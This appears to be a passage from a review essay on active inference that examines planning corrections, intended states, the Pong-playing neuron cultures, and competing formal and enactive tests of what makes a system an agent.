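
The planning correction determines how the agent uses its model to choose actions, and the other entropies determine what it values besides its preferences.

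### Testing the corrections

Nuijten and colleagues tested agents with different sets of corrections in three grid worlds, running each agent for 1,000 episodes in each world. In Frozen Lake, the agent has noisy sensors for holes in the ice and can switch on a scan that stays accurate from then on. In RockSample, there are three rocks of unknown quality. The agent can check a rock from a distance, collect it for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent has to find gold while avoiding pits and a monster. It can detect breezes, smells and glitter from nearby squares, and a scan sharpens these signals for only one step.

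| Agent | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | RockSample, good rocks collected | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Planning correction only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and next-state entropy | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 24.0% |
| Earlier method without the novelty prior | 95.6% | 1.00 | 0% | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 98.7% | 40.7% |

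The earlier method alternates between updating the agent's beliefs and recalculating its epistemic priors. It does well in Frozen Lake because the scan permanently reduces ambiguity. In the other two worlds, a check or a scan affects only one set of readings, so it is useful for what the agent learns about the layout or the rocks. Only the agent with all the corrections checks the rocks. The others go straight to the exit because collecting an unchecked rock loses reward on average.

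These results show that the entropy terms for observations matter a great deal for this kind of agent, but not that a reward maximiser needs them. The agents tested base their later actions on the predicted state of the world, but not on what a check might reveal. An agent that planned how it would react to the result of a check could value the check for the reward that follows, like the rat that reads the cue to find the cheese.

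The grid worlds also do not test whether an agent with epistemic terms needs the planning correction, because every agent with those terms had it. The experiments in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* come closer to testing this, because they compare agents with no correction, with the planning correction alone, and with epistemic priors alone.

In a T-maze, the agent with epistemic priors read the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. The other two agents never read the cue and found the reward about half the time. A second maze had unreliable movements, a safe place worth 0.33, and a goal worth 1 whose location the agent could learn from a cue. The agent with epistemic priors earned an average of 1.00, compared with 0.33 with no correction and 0.18 with the planning correction alone. Standard planning with G averaged 0.56 because it couldn't account for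 how the agent would react to the cue, while the recursive method of *Sophisticated Inference* averaged 0.96.

The third task, DoorKey, was to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nearest squares. The uncorrected agent succeeded in 4% of episodes, and the other two each succeeded in 89%. The paper concludes that the planning correction is necessary there, but the agent with epistemic priors did just as well without it. The case for combining the correction with epistemic priors therefore rests more on the mathematics and on examples like the gamble than on these experiments.

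### Whether this is a derivation

These results show that an agent can plan with G by minimising a variational free energy. They don't show that an agent that minimises free energy has to plan with G, because *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* chose the epistemic priors to produce G. The paper describes the priors as "constructed" so that the free energy breaks down into G and complexity. The key step of the proof leaves a remainder, and the priors are chosen to make it constant.

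The same method works for any score. Suppose a modeller wants a rat to avoid left turns. A prior proportional to exp(−number of left turns) makes the free energy equal to the expected number of left turns plus complexity, and a rat that minimises it will tend to turn right. The rat avoids left turns because the modeller chose that prior, not because the free energy principle requires it. The method therefore gives no reason to choose one score over another.

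The epistemic priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference is supposed to produce, whereas a prior normally represents what an agent believes before inference. The program therefore has to search for beliefs and priors that are consistent with each other. It found them reliably in the reported tests, but Nuijten and colleagues have no general proof that their version, which needs damping to stay stable, will always converge.

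Rewriting G in this way is still useful because it lets programs plan with standard methods for approximate inference. One such program handled DoorKey, which was too large for the existing programs that list every state and observation. The entropy form also lets researchers remove one term at a time and see what the agent stops doing. Nuijten and colleagues themselves write that only the choice of entropy corrections is specific to active inference, and that without any corrections, minimising free energy is just KL control.

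So their work makes the extra components explicit without deriving them from free energy minimisation. Some of these components are easier to justify than others. An agent controls its actions but not chance outcomes, which is a good reason to keep its beliefs about chance fixed to the model's probabilities and to commit to an action, whether or not one accepts the free energy principle. The epistemic terms have no such general justification, but a modeller can defend them by how well agents explore with them, or by evidence that animals and people value information they can't use.

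## Planning toward an intended state

A rat that scores only its next move or two can miss a goal ten moves away, but the computation needed to search further ahead grows quickly. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) propose a method that needs less computation, in which the agent commits to a final hidden state and works backwards from it. They also use this idea to classify behaviour, and apply the classification to an experiment in which neurons in a dish learned to play the video game Pong.

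### Reactive, "sentient" and intentional behaviour

| Kind of behaviour | How the system picks an action | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Brings about predicted sensations without anticipating the consequences of acting | None needed | A thermostat |
| "Sentient" | Predicts what each action would lead it to observe, and scores the result | P(u) = σ(−G) | Perhaps insects |
| Intentional | Does the same, but also penalises moves that leave the route to a chosen end state | P(u) = σ(−G − H) | Perhaps mammals |

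Here u is the agent's next move, which Friston and colleagues call a policy, although it isn't a sequence of actions. G is expected free energy, as before, and H is the new penalty.

"Sentient" is a technical label here and does not imply feeling. The rat in the T-maze is "sentient" because it compares the outcomes it expects from each turn, whether or not a shock hurts it. Friston and colleagues leave open whether a similar treatment could ever cover subjective experience.

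"Intentional" is also a technical term. An agent can work backwards from an end state only if it has precise beliefs about hidden states and how they connect. Friston and colleagues conclude that a baby could not, by definition, act intentionally. Since babies reach for toys, this definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word.

### Working backwards through a corridor

Suppose a corridor has four squares in a row, numbered 1 to 4, and a pit that opens off square 2. The rat can step forward, step back or stay where it is. From square 2 it can also drop into the pit, but it can't climb out. It starts on square 1 and intends to be on square 4.

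The rat works backward from square 4, first finding the squares from which it could get there in one step. It then does the same for each of those squares, and continues until it finds its own position.

| Steps left | Squares from which the rat can still arrive in time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Square 1 first appears with three steps left, so the rat's next move must take it to a square in the two-step list. It can reach only squares 1 and 2, and only square 2 is on that list. From there, it must move to square 3, the only square in the one-step list that it can reach. The last step takes it to square 4. The pit never appears in the table because no move leads out of it.

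H gives a large penalty to every square missing from the relevant list. At square 2, this rules out the pit, but also staying put and going back to square 1, even though the rat could still reach its goal after doing either. H therefore penalises delay as well as dead ends, so the rat takes the shortest route.

This method takes little computation because the rat only has to record which squares connect. With 360 states, working back 64 steps takes about 8 million yes-or-no checks, whereas an agent with five possible moves has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of 64 moves.

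The drawback of this saving is that the induction counts any move as possible if its probability is above a small threshold, so it treats a jump that succeeds one time in ten like a safe step. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only agents with precise goals and precise knowledge of how states follow one another.

### Preferences along the way and a final state

Now suppose that square 4 and the pit both smell of cheese, that the rest of the corridor has no smell, and that the rat scores the smell 2 higher than no smell. The rat has nothing left to learn. On square 2, looking one step ahead, it drops into the pit with probability 0.71 and moves forward with probability 0.10. If H adds a penalty of 10 to the squares off the route, the rat moves forward with probability above 0.999.

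A rat that relies on G alone would still choose the pit if it looked further ahead. Over ten steps, the pit provides the smell ten times and going to square 4 provides it nine times, so the pit better satisfies the rat's preferences over observations. An intended state can distinguish the two places because they are different hidden states, even though they smell the same.

A modeller could also separate them by putting the preferences in C over hidden states and applying them only at the last step. A rat that planned two moves ahead from square 2 would then go to square 4. But a rat that planned one move ahead would get no guidance, because no single move reaches the preferred square. Backward induction provides it. This resembles the goal shaping that Torresan and colleagues tested, in which each step has its own target, except that the agent works out the targets from its transition table,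 so nobody has to know the route beforehand.

The penalty is finite, so a strong enough preference can override the commitment. If the rat scored the smell 12 higher than no smell, it would jump into the pit despite a penalty of 10.

### Neurons that played Pong

For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew cortical neurons from mouse embryos and human stem cells on electrode arrays. Each array held about a million cells, according to *Playing Brains*, which discusses the experiment's ethics. Eight electrodes signalled the position of the ball in a simulated game of Pong by which of them fired and how fast. The computer moved the paddle up or down according to activity in two other regions of the culture.

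After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the culture received unpredictable stimulation for four seconds, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if the cultures acted to avoid unpredictable input, as the free energy principle suggests, they would learn to hit the ball.

They compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen, across 399 sessions including controls. Both the mouse and the human cultures made longer rallies in the later period. Three controls did not: arrays without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulation driven by random noise. The human cultures started worse than the mouse cultures and ended slightly better.

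In a second experiment, with 486 sessions, some cultures received unpredictable stimulation after a miss, others received four seconds of silence, and a third group received no feedback and played on without interruption. Only the cultures that received unpredictable stimulation improved significantly over time. In the later period, the cultures that received silence did better than those without feedback, though the effect was smaller. This is hard to explain if the cultures learn to avoid unpredictable input, since silence is entirely predictable. A possible answer is that the ball still restarted in a random direction after the silence, so a miss still led to unpredictable input.

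Friston and colleagues suggest that the cultures may be "sentient" but not intentional, because they never played as fluently as a simulated player with intended states. Both claims are uncertain. A culture could improve by learning a fixed response to each pattern of stimulation, without predicting what its responses would lead to. Kagan and colleagues point out that after a hit, the paddle often moved toward the ball's eventual return point before the ball had reached the back wall. This could be anticipation or a learned response to the ball's path. As for intention, the cultures might have played poorly because they had too little information about the ball. In pilot studies, they made longer rallies when the electrodes gave them more detail about it.

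### The objection to "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty neuroscientists questioned their central claim, that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour, in a letter titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). According to the Ethics Blog, published by a research ethics centre in Uppsala, they objected that such terms misrepresent the findings and that the Kagan paper oversold its importance.

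Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They wrote that they had meant the word to be "deflationary", like other technical terms in the field, such as "surprise". They also proposed that papers include glossaries. Friston and colleagues' paper, which Kagan co-wrote, has one.

The reply answers the charge that the experiment claimed to find feeling in a dish. But "sentience" was in the paper's title, where people could see it without reading the glossary. In a later letter, also described on the Ethics Blog, Rommelfanger, Ramos and Salles warned against assuming that such words keep their technical meaning once they reach the public. Even a sympathetic reader can slip back into the ordinary sense. In *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, Rouleau and Levin (2023) defend Kagan and colleagues against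 what they call gatekeeping, yet define sentience as "the capacity for subjective experience".

Friston and colleagues softened some of their wording between their 2023 manuscript and the journal version, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* (2025). In the manuscript's abstract, cultures "spontaneously learn to play Pong". In the journal version, they "modulated activity to improve gameplay", although the word "sentient" remains.

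### A player with no preference for hitting the ball

To imitate the cultures, Friston and colleagues simulated a player on a grid five units wide and six high. The ball moves diagonally, one unit at each step, and the player can move a one-unit paddle left or right or keep it still. The player's input is 30 pixels, each on or off, all of which become random after a miss. Its model has 40 hidden states that follow one another in a loop, plus a second factor for the paddle. At first, the model has no information about what any state looks like or whether the player controls the paddle.

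The simulation lasted 512 steps, or about two minutes of game time. The player missed the ball until about step 150, then began to play rallies of one to seven hits. Nobody had rewarded it or specified a preference for hitting the ball. Friston and colleagues explain that the player learned which states lead to unpredictable pixels. The ambiguity of these states raises G, so the player picks moves that avoid them.

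But ambiguity is only one part of G. If the player has flat preferences, the higher risk of a predictable picture can cancel out its lower ambiguity, as it did for the rat that could look at a plain wall or a random screen. The player has a reason to prefer the hit if it is unsure of the hidden state and a clear picture would reveal that state, since noise would give it no information. It would also have a reason if it preferred the game's usual pictures, because random pixels seldom form one.

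The simulation therefore shows that an agent can select actions that look purposeful even if C contains no entry for the apparent purpose. The player seems to want to hit the ball because the experimenters attached the noise to misses and G favors informative observations. If they had attached the noise to hits, the same player would have had reason to dodge the ball. For the rat, by contrast, the scores for cheese and shock in C determine which arm it enters after reading the cue.

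Avoiding ambiguity was not enough in a harder game. On a grid eight units wide and four high, the ball travels further sideways and comes back sooner. The player took about twice as long to learn, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. It could act to avoid a miss only when one was imminent, and by then the paddle was often too far away.

Friston and colleagues then made the hits intended states. In the same harder game, the player produced rallies of four to six after about a minute and played fluently by about the third minute. The run without intended states had lasted only two minutes, so some of the final difference may come from extra practice. The advantage is modest in the early rallies, which are a fairer comparison.

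### The maze and the Tower of Hanoi

The next simulation combines preferences with an intended state. An agent moves through a maze of white and black squares and can see only the colour of the square it is on. It first explored for 256 steps, driven by the value of learning what each square looked like, and didn't return to any square until it had seen them all. Friston and colleagues then gave it a target location and a preference for white squares.

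When the log odds in favour of white were 1, the agent took a short cut across a black square. When they were 4, it took a route of about 20 steps entirely on white squares. The stronger preference removed moves onto black squares from the table of possible moves, so the induction did not include them. C therefore changed the agent's route to the destination set by the intended state.

The Tower of Hanoi simulation shows the largest effect. The agent rearranges four coloured balls on three towers to match a target, which is one of 360 possible arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. Both already knew the effects of their moves and evaluated only the next one. The agent with preferences over observations solved problems of up to four moves and failed all longer ones. The agent with an intended arrangement solved every problem, including some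 that needed eight moves or more.

The first agent gets partway to the target because some arrangements look more like it than others. But suppose a red ball is in the right place, on top of a ball that isn't. The agent has to remove the red ball before it can replace the one below. Removing the red ball makes the arrangement look less like the target, so an agent that judges each move by resemblance has a reason not to do it.

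The two agents in this comparison differ in both the kind of goal they have and how far they plan. The successful agent has a goal defined over hidden states and a procedure that looks back as many as 64 moves, while the other has ordinary preferences and looks one move ahead. Testing whether the kind of goal matters would require an agent that has ordinary preferences but plans as far as the successful one. In this puzzle, the picture reveals the arrangement exactly, so both kinds of goal specify the same end point. The longer planning range therefore probably accounts for most of the difference in performance.

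In all these simulations, someone had to supply the intended state. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026), a higher level of the agent's model supplies it instead. The simulated rodent collects rewards from four locations in a fixed order, and the locations change from one block of trials to the next. The higher level learns the order and passes the next location down as an intended state, and the lower level finds a way there. But the agent learns which locations to intend by finding rewards there, so its intentions still depend on an outcome that the designers singled out.

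### Whether KL control and reinforcement learning are reactive

Friston and colleagues class two other methods as reactive. One is model-free reinforcement learning, such as Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of how good each action is in each state and takes the best action for its current state. This fits their definition because the table summarises past rewards and the agent doesn't predict where an action will lead. If someone blocked a passage in the maze, a rat with a transition table could correct the entry for that passage and choose another route at once, whereas a Q-learning rat would have to relearn the values by trying the moves.

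The other method classified as reactive is KL control. Friston and colleagues describe it as choosing actions that bring "anticipated" states close to preferred ones, when the agent is certain of its present state. This conflicts with the definition of reactive behaviour as involving no anticipation of what an action will lead to.

They may have in mind that KL control ignores uncertainty about observations, but their definition of reactive behaviour doesn't include uncertainty. Adding it would have odd results. Before the rat in the T-maze reads the cue, it is unsure where the cheese is, so it would count as "sentient". Once it has read a perfect cue, it knows its state and can predict each observation exactly, so G reduces to risk and the rat is doing KL control. It would then count as reactive, even though it still predicts the result of each turn and compares it with C.

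Another defence of calling KL control reactive is that the controller can work out its responses in advance and then look them up. But an agent that minimises G can do this too, like the one described earlier that calculates its scores beforehand for every combination of state and belief, so it would also count as reactive. It is more consistent to classify agents by whether they use a model of what each action leads to, either when they act or when they prepare the table. By this test, KL control is a form of planning, while Q-learning is still reactive.

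Friston and colleagues also claim that reinforcement learning can explain neither "sentient" nor intentional behaviour. Their simulations don't test this claim, because they compare active inference agents only with each other. The claim is also too broad, since Friston and colleagues acknowledge that model-based reinforcement learning selects actions "after simulating possible futures", which is what they require of a "sentient" agent.

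Even in the corridor, a reward maximiser with a correct model can find the route without an intended state. If it loses one point for every move until it reaches square 4, it can work backwards and give squares 4, 3, 2 and 1 the values 0, −1, −2 and −3, while in the pit it would keep losing points forever. These values are the negatives of the distances to the goal, and Van de Maele and colleagues define their version of H as a penalty proportional to that distance. The rat therefore takes the same three steps whether it maximises reward or plans toward an intended state. Friston and colleagues distinguish the two methods by saying that an intended state is a goal in the space of hidden states, whereas reinforcement learning defines goals through rewards, but a reward can also depend on a hidden state.

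## Tests for whether such a system is an agent

Someone who saw only the rat's route through the corridor couldn't tell whether it was maximising reward or planning toward an intended state. Whether that matters depends on what makes a system an agent, and researchers have proposed very different tests. Five cases help to compare them:

- a thermostat that turns on a heater whenever the room is colder than 20 °C
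- a passive predictor, which learns from what it observes but can't act
- the rat in the glass box, which wrongly believes that its two buttons steer the cart
- a lookup table that lists what a planning rat would do in the T-maze after every possible series of observations, and does the same
- a bacterium that swims toward sugar

### Actions caused by beliefs and preferences

Wilson and colleagues think that the usual definition of an AI agent, a system that pursues goals independently, leaves out too much of what people mean by agency. They draw on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that people's beliefs and desires cause their actions, and they propose three criteria:

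- Intentionality: the system acts on its own beliefs, desires, intentions or plans.
- Rationality: its decisions follow, by logic or probability, from its understanding of the world.
- Explainability: an observer can explain its actions by tracing them back to those beliefs and desires.

For example, someone turns on the light to get to the fridge because they want to eat and believe the fridge is in the kitchen. Wilson and colleagues argue that an active inference agent meets all three criteria, because expected free energy links its actions to its beliefs and preferences.

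This test can distinguish systems that do the same thing for different reasons. A rat that turns right by habit and happens to find cheese fails the test, because its preference for cheese did not influence the turn.

The rationality criterion is less secure, because an agent that draws its actions at random doesn't always optimise expected free energy. Wilson and colleagues say that an active inference agent's decision mechanism always does, so any irrational behaviour must come from its beliefs, preferences or assumptions. But after reading the cue, the illustrative rat with a policy precision of 1 enters the shock arm about twice in a thousand trials, although it gives that move the worst score.

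Wilson and colleagues support the explainability criterion partly by pointing out that anyone can inspect an active inference model's beliefs and preferences. But nobody can inspect a person's brain that way, so if explainability required it, people would not be agents. If explainability requires only that beliefs and desires cause the action, it adds little to the intentionality criterion.

The paper's measure of agency, empowerment, ignores preferences, so it can't be used to tell whether preferences cause actions. Objective empowerment depends on what the agent's actions do, while subjective empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues use, depends on what the agent believes they do. Once the rat in the glass box knows where the cheese is, it has a subjective empowerment of 1 bit and an objective empowerment of 0. A thermostat can have 1 bit of objective empowerment because the heater changes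 the temperature, but its subjective empowerment can't be calculated because it has no beliefs about its actions.

A more direct test would be to change C, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent acts differently. Suppose the rat has just read "right", and someone swaps the scores for cheese and shock. The complete rat's probability of going left rises from 0.002 to 0.95, while a rat that acts only from habit acts as it would have without the swap. The tester would have to try several situations, though, because the swap doesn't change what the rat does before it reads the cue.

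Wilson and colleagues also propose that as the empowerment of AI systems grows, governance should shift from external constraints toward shaping their preferences.

### Correct beliefs and optimal actions

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently describe a machine as having beliefs and a goal. They assume the observer knows the machine's internal states, how each input changes them, and which output each state produces.

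The observer needs an interpretation map, which assigns a belief to every internal state of the machine. A belief here is a probability distribution over the hidden states of some imagined world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which introduced these maps, describes a machine that receives two kinds of observation and stores only the difference between their counts. Suppose the observations are tosses of a coin that lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, with both equally likely at first. Each head triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail cuts them to a third. The map can therefore assign odds of 9 to 1, or a belief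 of 0.9, to a lead of two heads. One more head increases the lead to three, to which the map assigns odds of 27 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

This machine reasons, but Biehl and Virgo do not call it an agent, because it has no goal and takes no actions. To add both, they use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard description of a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the true state of the world. It specifies:

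- the hidden states, the available actions and the possible sensor readings
- how likely each next state and reading is after each action
- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action

A solution to the POMDP always picks the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A machine passes the test if it has a consistent interpretation map and always outputs the best action for the belief the map assigns to its current state. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

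A machine with three internal states is enough for a simplified T-maze, in which the arms don't trap the rat and it can reach any place in one move.

| Internal state | Output | Assigned belief about the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Go to the cue | Left or right, 50% each |
| Seen "left" | Go left | Certainly on the left |
| Seen "right" | Go right | Certainly on the right |

The machine starts in the waiting state, changes state when it reads the cue, and stays in its new state. If the cue is reliable, these beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Suppose cheese is worth 1 point and a shock −2, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Getting cheese at every step is then worth 10 points. Reading the cue first delays this by one step, so it is worth 9. Trying an arm first also reveals where the cheese is, but loses half a point on average, for a total of 8.5. The machine therefore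 outputs the best action in every state, so it passes the test.

The same machine also solves a POMDP in which the cue points to the shock, a shock earns one point and cheese loses two. On this reading, a machine that has seen "right" believes the shock is on the right and wants to get it. Its supposed model rules out finding cheese there, but when it does, the consistency condition isn't violated, because it doesn't cover inputs the model treats as impossible. Biehl and Virgo want to allow for such mistaken models, since an agent can reason consistently from false beliefs, but this means that a machine's internal workings don't determine what it believes or wants.

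Any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and its input can also pass this test. An observer can imagine a world that goes through the same states in step with the machine and rewards whatever the machine does. The machine's state then counts as an exact belief about the hidden state, and all its actions count as optimal. Excluding such cases would require restricting which POMDPs are allowed.

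The test is too strict in other ways. It covers only exact Bayesian reasoning, but active inference agents usually approximate it. A rat that draws its actions at random fails under the POMDP its designer had in mind, because it doesn't always take the best action. Noise inside a machine can also make it fail. All the states that could come next after a given input must stand for the same belief. If noise can move the machine from any state to any other after any input, then all its states must stand for one belief. The machine could then have only one output, because an optimal policy assigns one action to each belief. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as one precise example and don't claim that all agents are rational.

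Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) extend the approach in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* to any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. They define a belief as a set of possible states of the world, without probabilities, and allow the system to forget things it once knew. They prove that an observer can interpret every such system as having beliefs about its environment and acting to stay within the limits.

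"Every" includes a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its single belief never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and see no need to take it seriously, but they don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is. They also stress that the observer decides where the system's boundary is and what the system is trying to do.

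### Behaviour alone

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave out internal states and assume that the observer knows only how the system would respond to any series of inputs, and with what probabilities. The title refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

The observer then looks for an imaginary environment in which this behaviour makes sense. The environment includes a success signal that the system can't see. If no other behaviour is more likely to produce at least one success, the observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and is trying to succeed. The system doesn't need to store C, because its goal is part of the observer's description.

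In this framework, goals and beliefs are hard to separate. Suppose a system's first move succeeds 90% of the time and takes it to room X. If the move fails, it ends up in room Y. The rooms look the same, but only button A brings success in X, and only button B brings success in Y. A system that wants to succeed at least once should press B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer who sees it press B might conclude that it is sure it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that one can always describe an ideally rational system as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded.

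They also prove that every system has at least one such interpretation. If the system's behaviour is deterministic, there is even an environment in which no other behaviour would do as well. The observer only has to imagine a world where any departure from what the system actually does permanently ruins its chances. This works for inanimate objects such as doorstops as well as for people. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say that their work calls into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

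A system that acts at random can be optimal only if every action it might take is equally good. This result is awkward for active inference. At the junction, a rat with a precision of 1 goes to the cue half the time and into each arm a quarter of the time. An observer who treats the rat as ideally rational must conclude that it is indifferent between all three options, but its designer knows that it gives the cue a better score.

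Acting randomly can be the best strategy for a system with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of the "absent-minded driver", who has to leave a road at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always exiting or never exiting is sure to fail, but tossing a coin at each exit works a quarter of the time. The rat has no such memory problem to explain its random choices.

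Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet be used to tell which interpretations are useful. They aim to explain in what sense even a thermostat acts like an agent, and they leave open whether a true agent needs something more.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* comes close to this approach, although it is written from within active inference. It defines agency as the process of making and executing decisions. It interprets the probability of what will happen to a system as the system's preferences when no action is specified, and as its predictions when one is. Any system that satisfies the paper's assumptions therefore has preferences, whether or not it stores them. The paper concludes that a reinforcement learning agent that satisfies these assumptions behaves like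 some active inference agent. But this equivalence in behaviour doesn't show that the reinforcement learning agent contains a C that influences its choices.

### Systems for which outcomes matter

All these tests allow a programmer to supply the system's preferences, but enactive theories of mind, which treat the mind as continuous with life, do not. *The Problem of Meaning* describes two properties that Di Paolo and others regard as necessary for agency. The first is autonomy, which means that the system consists of processes that depend on one another to keep going. For instance, a cell's membrane holds its chemicals together, and those chemicals rebuild the membrane. The second is adaptivity, the system's ability to detect when it is drifting toward the limits of what it can survive and change course in time.

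Swapping preferences is the easiest way to see the case against a designer's C. If a programmer swaps the scores of cheese and shock, the simulated rat will seek shocks and the program will run just as well, but if a biologist rewired a bacterium to swim away from sugar and toward poison, it would die. Sugar is good for the bacterium because of the bacterium's own activity, whereas cheese is good for the simulated rat only because someone gave it a high score. A better planner would make the rat more effective at reaching high-scoring outcomes, but wouldn't make those outcomes matter any more to it.

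Wilson and colleagues nearly concede this point. They write that an action done on someone else's behalf isn't fully autonomous, because it conforms to the other person's mental states. A rat that acts on a programmer's preferences might be an example.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that the origin of a system's norms matters. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all persist or return to a stable state, but users decide what a thermostat is for, while a cell's parts have a function because they help to maintain the cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson also require an agent to anticipate possible futures and adjust how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly, so it needs something like planning as well as self-maintenance. They say that having an internal purpose is one sign among several and can't by itself separate every organism from every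 possible machine.

They keep active inference as a modelling tool but deny that it can identify which systems produce their own boundaries and norms. According to *The Problem of Meaning*, Nave similarly objects that organisms constantly replace their material, so a modeller has to know what holds an organism together before drawing a Markov blanket around it.

Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, works out an enactive view within active inference. If you are standing under a shower that is too hot, the best explanation of what you feel is that the shower is too hot, and any test you run will confirm it. Accurate beliefs alone would leave you there to get burned. To get you out, the brain must treat being burned as improbable and act like a "crooked scientist" who alters the world to protect a favourite theory.

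A modeller can always add a prior that makes the agent leave the shower, but Bruineberg traces such priors to the agent's own history. A skilled footballer sees a gap between two defenders as a place to run because years of practice have shaped what stands out. On this view, an agent's most basic sense of itself is "I can", an awareness of what its body can do that comes before any explicit goal. Survival can't be the only source of such priors, since people skip dinner to finish a paper.

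Enactive theorists have a related answer to the problem of purposes that don't help survival. A habit such as smoking keeps itself going because the processes behind it depend on regular repetition, and the smoker comes to value things that sustain it. Di Paolo has suggested building robots that acquire such habits, so the enactive view doesn't exclude machines in principle.

But this makes it harder to say which systems are agents. Suppose a simulated rat's habit of turning left grows stronger with every left turn and fades without practice. The habit sustains itself, even if the rat's preferences play no part in its choices. An enactivist can reply that the habit is stored as a single number, not as a network of processes that support one another, but then has to say how much of a network is enough for agency.

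### The reply from active inference

*The Problem of Meaning* defends active inference by distinguishing the "mere" active inference of coupled pendulums from "adaptive" active inference. In the adaptive kind, a system selects among courses of action by their expected free energy, so it can change its relation to its surroundings. The paper argues that adaptive active inference can model the kind of autonomy that habits have.

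The paper's main example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and others, which used expected free energy to choose between swimming straight ahead and tumbling. It tumbled while it still had something to learn about the effects of tumbling, and swam ahead when it expected to reach more food. The simulation reproduced at least some of the food-seeking behavior of real bacteria. The paper interprets the rise and fall of free energy as feedback to the agent on how well it is doing.

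Di Paolo and colleagues object that a system that always returns to its steady state forgets its history, while living things change in lasting ways as they develop and learn. *The Problem of Meaning* replies that if an agent balances exploration with pursuing its preferences, it never settles into one pattern for long, and its history can shape how it moves between patterns. It also argues that the steady state and the Markov blanket are idealisations that a real organism can violate for a time.

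These replies make a good case that active inference can model the behaviour of a system that looks after itself, but they don't show that running the model produces such a system. The simulated bacterium does not starve if it swims the wrong way, and the paper says that the simulation models habit-like autonomy but not biological autonomy. It adds that formal models with the history-dependent dynamics it describes have yet to be built. The appeal to idealisation also limits the role of Markov blankets. If real organisms only roughly have them, a blanket may be useful for describing an agent, but it can't be what makes the organism an agent.

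### The five cases

The table gives each test's result. In the POMDP and behaviour columns, "yes" means only that an observer can consistently describe the system as an agent.

| Case | Preferences cause its actions | Solves a POMDP | Behaviour alone | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passive predictor | No | No | Trivially | No |
| Simulated rat with dead buttons | Yes | Yes, if it always takes its best option | Yes | No |
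| Lookup table | No | Depends on what it remembers | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Depends on how it chooses | Not if it is too noisy | Yes, but not uniquely | Yes |

The thermostat solves a POMDP that rewards heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. Its internal state records the last reading, which the observer can interpret as a belief about the room. Wilson and colleagues' criteria exclude it because it doesn't choose actions using beliefs about what the heater will do. Enactive theorists exclude it because a freezing house has no effect on the thermostat, except that it keeps the heater on. That would still be true if an engineer added predictions about the heater.

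The passive predictor fails Biehl and Virgo's test only because it has no outputs. Connecting the coin-counting machine to a screen that shows its current belief gives it an output. A POMDP can then reward accurate forecasts, for example by penalising squared error. The best output is the belief itself, so the machine passes, although it reasons exactly as before. On the behaviour-only approach, it passes even without a screen, because doing nothing is its only possible behaviour and so no other behaviour could do better.

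The rat with dead buttons tests whether an agent's actions must have effects. Wilson and colleagues' criteria concern what happens before the button press, and neither Biehl and Virgo nor McGregor and colleagues take the real environment into account, so by all three accounts the rat is an agent with a false belief. Enactive theorists expect an agent to regulate its relation to its surroundings, which the rat can't do with dead buttons. But they would still count a living rat in the same box as an agent, because it keeps itself alive in other ways. Their verdict on the simulated rat therefore depends more on its not being alive than on the buttons.

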